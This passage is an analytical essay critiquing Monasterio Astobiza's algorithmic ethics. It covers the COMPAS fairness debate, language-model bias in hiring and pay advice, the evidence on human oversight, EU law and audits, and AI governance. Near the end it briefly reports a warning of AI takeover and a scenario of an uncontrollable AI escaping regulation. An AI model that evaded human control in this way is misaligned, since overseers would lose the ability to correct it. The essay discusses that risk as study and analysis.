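He considers the gravest case to be COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, now called Equivant, calculates the scores from 137 questions on topics such as past arrests, friends' drug use and whether a parent ever went to jail. Race is not one of the questions, but Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica for its article *Machine Bias* that it is hard to leave out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy.

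The 2021 article places the program in a district of California. ProPublica in fact studied Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them with public criminal records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10 (not from 0, as *Ética algorítmica* has it). The reporters counted 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as "higher risk". Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people and gave these results:

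| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| People rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low one.

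The reporters made a mistake in building the two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting it changes the first and last rows but has little effect on the error rates, so the accusation still holds.

Monasterio Astobiza illustrates the disparity with two arrests for petty theft. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, stole tools worth $86.35 from a shop. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when a woman shouted. COMPAS gave Prater a risk score of 3 and Borden an 8. Two years later, Prater was serving eight years for another theft, and Borden had not been charged with any new crimes.

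Reporters chose the pair to illustrate the error rates, but two people cannot establish a racial bias. Age may explain part of the difference. ProPublica's own analysis found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score, and that defendants under 25 were about 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants with similar records.

*Ética algorítmica* also calls the scores *penas*, or sentences, as if the program had punished Borden more severely than Prater. A score is only advice to a judge, although it can affect the sentence. In Wisconsin, a prosecutor and defence lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower. The judge saw Zilly's high score for violence and imposed two years in prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

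### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk score meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten defendants who received one reoffended. Statisticians call this predictive parity. The company argued that an unbiased score produces unequal error rates when one group reoffends more often. ProPublica conceded that a higher reoffending rate would lead to more Black defendants being rated higher risk, but replied that COMPAS had exaggerated the difference. It rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, when 51% reoffended, and only 35% of white defendants, when 39% did.

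The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to say otherwise. An invented example shows how the answers can diverge, even if the program works equally well in both groups by the judge's standard:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
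| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders it flags | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both. Yet a non-reoffender in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in Group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there, and its mistaken flags are spread over a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

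The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is unavoidable. She writes *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of flagged people who do, FNR for the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR for the share of non-reoffenders it flags. These four quantities always satisfy

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

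In the example, both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. The formula gives an FPR of 40% when *p* is 0.5 and 10% when *p* is 0.2. Two groups with different values of *p* and the same PPV cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the tool makes no false accusations or catches nobody.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, meaning that among people given a 30% risk, 30% of each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The result also applies to human judges' predictions,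 so a court would still face the problem if it stopped using COMPAS.

Different reoffending rates account for most of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County, but not all of it. If the program had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags had been equally reliable, Chouldechova's formula would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual figure was 1.9. The rest of the gap reflects how COMPAS distributed its scores and where ProPublica set the cutoff.

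The reoffending rates are also a problem because they count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that say the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will catch a larger share of Black offenders than of other offenders, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will overstate how much more often Black people offend. Northpointe's test could not detect this because it compares the scores with the same arrests. Monasterio Astobiza's point about practices and contexts is stronger here than anything he says about programmers' prejudices.

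### Which definition of fairness?

In 2017 Monasterio Astobiza simply reported that COMPAS was biased. In 2021 he asked, rightly, which definition of fairness a designer is using, and complained that computer scientists seldom consult philosophers about it. He lists six definitions but omits calibration and predictive parity, so Northpointe's side of the dispute is missing. He omits calibration even though his source for one of the six is *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017).

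Some of his wording is too loose to apply. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the source for two of the definitions, make them depend on what people actually go on to do:

- Equalised odds requires that the program be equally likely to flag reoffenders from each group, and equally likely to flag non-reoffenders from each group. Monasterio Astobiza asks for equal chances of a positive or negative label, without mentioning the real outcome. Taken literally, that requires the program to flag the same share of each group, which is a different standard called statistical parity.
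- Equal opportunity requires equal treatment only among people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. He writes that groups must have equal "positive rates", when the definition concerns *true* positive rates. For COMPAS the favourable outcome is staying out of trouble, and the program gave a low score to 55% of such Black defendants and 77% of such white defendants.

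He also lists individual fairness and "fairness through awareness" separately, although they are the same idea. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires a program to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Somebody has to decide first what counts as similar, which is hard in the case of Prater and Borden. Prater's record was far worse, but Borden was 23 years younger, and young people reoffend more often. Whether the program treated them unfairly depends on whether a court should hold a defendant's youth against her.

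Monasterio Astobiza raises the question but still sides with ProPublica, whose study he considers rigorous enough to prove the bias. He doesn't say why equal error rates should matter more than a score meaning the same thing for each group. There is a good argument for putting error rates first when a high score can keep someone in jail, because a false alarm then hurts a person who would have done no harm. The argument is weaker when a high score brings drug treatment or other help.

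Equalizing error rates also has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while keeping flags equally reliable, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let the reliability of the flags differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. But then two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race, which many people would also call discrimination. Hiding race from the program won't help, because other information can often reveal it, as Hardt and colleagues point out.

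### Bias in newer systems

The large language models that employers now use to screen job applicants can discriminate in a direction that Monasterio Astobiza would not expect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, CVs that differed in the applicant's apparent race or sex. In simple tests, telling the models to avoid bias seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

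In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues asked several language models what salary a candidate should request. The models often suggested less for women than for equally qualified men. In one example, OpenAI's o3 suggested $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man.

Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer hold. The studies' opposite results still count against the idea that a program simply inherits society's prejudices. A model can favour women when choosing whom to interview and disadvantage them when advising on pay, so a company that tests only one task could easily miss the bias in the other.

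## Human oversight, audits and international rules as remedies

Monasterio Astobiza closes *Ética algorítmica* by suggesting that one essential principle of algorithmic ethics "could be" that no intelligent or semi-intelligent machine should make decisions affecting people without final human supervision. He argues that only human beings, as moral agents, can understand the subtleties and complexities of situations that affect other human beings.

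Taken literally, the rule covers far too much. Traffic lights and anti-lock brakes make decisions that affect people, and so did the safeguard that paused trading during the Flash Crash, when a human supervisor would have been too slow to help. The rule makes more sense for decisions about mortgages and prison terms, where the stakes are high and a short delay does little harm.

It also combines the claim that people judge such cases better than machines do with the claim that a person must answer for the decision. He argues only for the first, but the second can hold without it. A judge who predicts reoffending less accurately than a program may still owe the defendant reasons. A ministry can also discipline an official who signs every computer-generated refusal without reading it, even though the signature did not improve the decisions.

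### Do people judge better?

In an early critique of such rules, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Most of the evidence suggested that people could not do what these policies required. London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants. Explanations did not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

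Later research on judges is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal courts. Comparing judges with algorithms fairly is hard there because researchers can see whether a released defendant reoffends, but not what a jailed one would have done. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly addressed this by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. In their simulation, an algorithm could either cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had given too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants charged with minor offences.

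Other results favour the judges. One study in the review found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, made more errors than judges and recommended cash bail too readily. Another found that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they noticed relevant details in the case file, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges used the extra information badly and jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. This is good evidence that the subtleties matter and that some judges fail to grasp them.

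The first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, tested the effect of giving judges a score while leaving them the final decision. Judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on such scores. The evidence supports Green's concern that judges override advice badly more than his concern that they defer to it. In Virginia, for example, judges who departed from a program's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

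These studies cover only a few tools, almost all in American courts. A benefits clerk with hundreds of files may lack the time and standing that a judge has to disagree with a computer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. There is little evidence from ordinary offices because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual.

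*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of one model and one task, points out that even a good reviewer in public services can correct only the cases they are sent. If a benefits program sends an official only the applications it classifies with low confidence, the official will never see the ones it wrongly rejects with high confidence.

### Who answers for the decision?

The claim about accountability doesn't depend on who predicts better, so this evidence doesn't refute it. But putting a person at the end of the process may not provide accountability. Green argues that oversight rules shift the blame from the managers who chose a system to front-line staff who have little power over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

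The person held accountable should therefore be able to change the system or stop using it. Green proposes that a public agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This procedure addresses Monasterio Astobiza's complaint about the lack of democratic deliberation better than his own rule does. It would be harder to apply to a bank, which has no electorate, so a regulator would probably have to approve the algorithm.

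### What European law requires

When he wrote the article, the EU had already adopted a weaker version of his rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

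The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could hire someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The rule can therefore apply to the agency even if an employee of the lender makes the final decision.

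Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act therefore takes human fallibility into account, which Monasterio Astobiza's rule does not. But it is weaker than his rule because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

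Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but that July an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating borrowers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025.

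Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" but, unlike Monasterio Astobiza, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

The delay at least gives regulators time to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to expensive trials. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a stop button, but not that they notice mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens, and a regulator could slip files with known errors into a bank's review queue.

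### Audits and unequal rules

Monasterio Astobiza wants civil society and public authorities to promote consultancies and audits that examine data-intensive systems for social, legal and ethical harm. He also asks whether big data should have an independent external regulator, but says that nobody knows which ethical standards it should apply and that moral philosophers have never agreed on any. He leaves the matter to public policy.

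The COMPAS dispute showed that this difficulty is real, because an auditor who chose ProPublica's test of fairness would reach a different verdict from one who chose Northpointe's. But an audit can be useful without a complete moral theory if the law fixes the test in advance, as New York City's does for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated tools have needed an independent bias audit every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so if a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's ratio is 0.6. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

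Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by saying that a recruiter makes the decision, so a claim of human oversight can keep the software from being inspected.

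The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, but they choose and pay their own auditors. The requirement covers Facebook, whose housing adverts Monasterio Astobiza criticised. The GDPR requires companies and public bodies to assess the risks before they process data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The AI Act will add checks on high-risk systems, but these have been delayed, and in most cases the provider will carry them out itself.

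A discrimination audit often needs data that privacy law protects, because auditors cannot compare results for two ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

Monasterio Astobiza supports outside control by comparing the rules for universities and companies. A university researcher who wants to study big data or design algorithms needs approval from an ethics committee, while a company can do the same research without anyone's approval. He finds it paradoxical that strict rules apply to people who seek knowledge for society's benefit but not to people who seek profit, especially as companies now hold more of the knowledge.

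A Facebook experiment illustrates his point. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some positive or negative posts from 689,003 users to see whether this changed the mood of their own posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Cornell University, where some of the work took place, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

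The argument shows that an employer's legal status is a poor reason to protect research subjects less, but not which rules should change, since relaxing the universities' rules would also remove the inequality. Rules based on the risk to the people affected would be better. The AI Act partly takes this approach. It also reverses the imbalance he described by exempting AI systems built solely for scientific research.

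Monasterio Astobiza weakened this contrast in a 2021 article, where he wrote that technology companies usually have ethics committees to supervise their research. But a company can ignore or abolish its own committee. Google dissolved an external AI ethics council in April 2019, just over a week after announcing it. In the same article, he also warned that self-regulation would lead to "ethics washing", in which companies only appear responsible.

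### Building ethics into the machine

Monasterio Astobiza describes three approaches to machine ethics:

- **Top-down:** The programmer chooses general principles and installs them in advance. He thinks this suits utilitarian and Kantian ethics. The machine perceives a situation, generates possible actions and calculates the utility of each.
- **Bottom-up:** The programmer leaves the rules open, and a neural network learns from cases and from interaction with other agents. He links this to Aristotle's ethics of virtue.
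- **Hybrid:** The machine combines absolute rules with flexible behaviour that depends on the situation.

The top-down procedure fits only a utilitarian, since a Kantian does not choose actions by adding up their utility. Monasterio Astobiza's hybrid example has a worse problem. It combines the absolute rule "do not kill" with the flexible rule "kill if killing saves more lives than not doing so". A machine could not follow both, so the hybrid needs an order of priority between them.

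*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its AI models, combines a few absolute prohibitions with a general preference for judgement over rules. When values conflict, the model is meant to give priority to not undermining human oversight. This is a hybrid in Monasterio Astobiza's sense, except that the model learns the written principles through training, so nobody can be sure that it will follow them.

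In 2021 Monasterio Astobiza turned to "ethics by design", which means building values into a technology throughout its development. The machine need not have any moral sense. His most precise example is differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. A procedure M has this property if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S,

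P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If a hospital publishes statistics with ε set at 0.1, adding one patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. He writes that an observer cannot tell whether a given person's data were included. This is slightly too strong, because the method limits what an observer can learn but does not prevent them from learning anything.

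Monasterio Astobiza also presents ethics by design as a way to prevent discrimination, but differential privacy does not do that. A bank could protect every customer's record with it and still learn to refuse loans to people from a poor district. Designers have to specify and test each value separately.

### A climate panel for AI

His 2021 article distinguishes soft ethical governance, such as technical standards from ISO and IEEE, from hard governance, which uses law to prohibit a technology when its risks exceed its benefits. He notes that many authors prefer soft rules because they do not hold back innovation, but warns that the most important actors may have incentives not to cooperate. His proposal tries to keep both approaches by having the regulator set the principles and the market apply them, which leaves much to the companies he suspects of ethics washing.

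He compares AI with climate change, because no country can deal with the risks alone. He fears that countries worried about falling behind will skip safety precautions, much as herders who share a pasture each gain by adding another animal until together they destroy the grass. Yet in the same article he says AI is not a zero-sum game, since nobody loses by sharing algorithms, infrastructure or talent.

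These two views are compatible. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or race, with these invented payoffs (A's first):

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country gains by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. The total varies from 4 to 6, so the game is not zero-sum and the countries have something to negotiate about. In 2017 he had wrongly used the term "zero-sum", although such a race can leave everyone worse off.

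Monasterio Astobiza overstates how freely countries can share technology. Two laboratories can use the same algorithm at once, but not the same chip, and a military lead disappears when a rival gets the technology. The table also shows why soft rules may fail, because a voluntary code doesn't change the payoffs. An agreement would have to make racing less attractive, for example through inspections and penalties.

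Monasterio Astobiza proposes an ethics committee of governments, industry and civil society, modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But the climate panel only assesses research, and governments negotiate emissions in separate talks. A committee built the same way would give the world a shared account of the risks but would have no power to stop a race.

Two existing bodies resemble the climate panel more than his committee. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over US objection. The panel is meant to summarise evidence each year without prescribing policy. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared that month, brings together more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and also leaves policy to governments. His idea of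 a forum for governments, companies and civil society is closer to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created along with the panel. None of the three can order a company or a country to slow down.

The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel cannot help with his clearest demand for hard law, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He defines these as AI-directed weapons that need no human supervision or control, and wants them banned to prevent conflicts from escalating. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban there.

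### His view of advanced AI

In 2017 Monasterio Astobiza was worried about platforms and phones that change how people relate to one another, and about the habit of attributing intelligence to a satnav or a humanoid robot, since he believed that the AI of the time had no real intelligence. He wrote that these things gradually alter how people understand reality, and he considered that more dramatic than the film scenario in which a superintelligence destroys humanity. He thought a malevolent AI was perhaps not the greatest danger.

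By 2021 he was taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. He called an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence unlikely but possible, and said that if one began to act as an independent agent, any attempt by governments to regulate it would fail. Governance works by limiting what developers may do, so it has to be in place before that happens. He therefore urged countries to reach agreement as soon as possible.

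This is a good argument for acting early, even if the danger is improbable. But acting early would require an agreement restricting which systems developers may build, and a way to check that they comply, and he specifies neither. Human supervision would not replace these, since it works only if people can still stop the system.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, suggested a much shorter deadline. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and a more resilient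 society.
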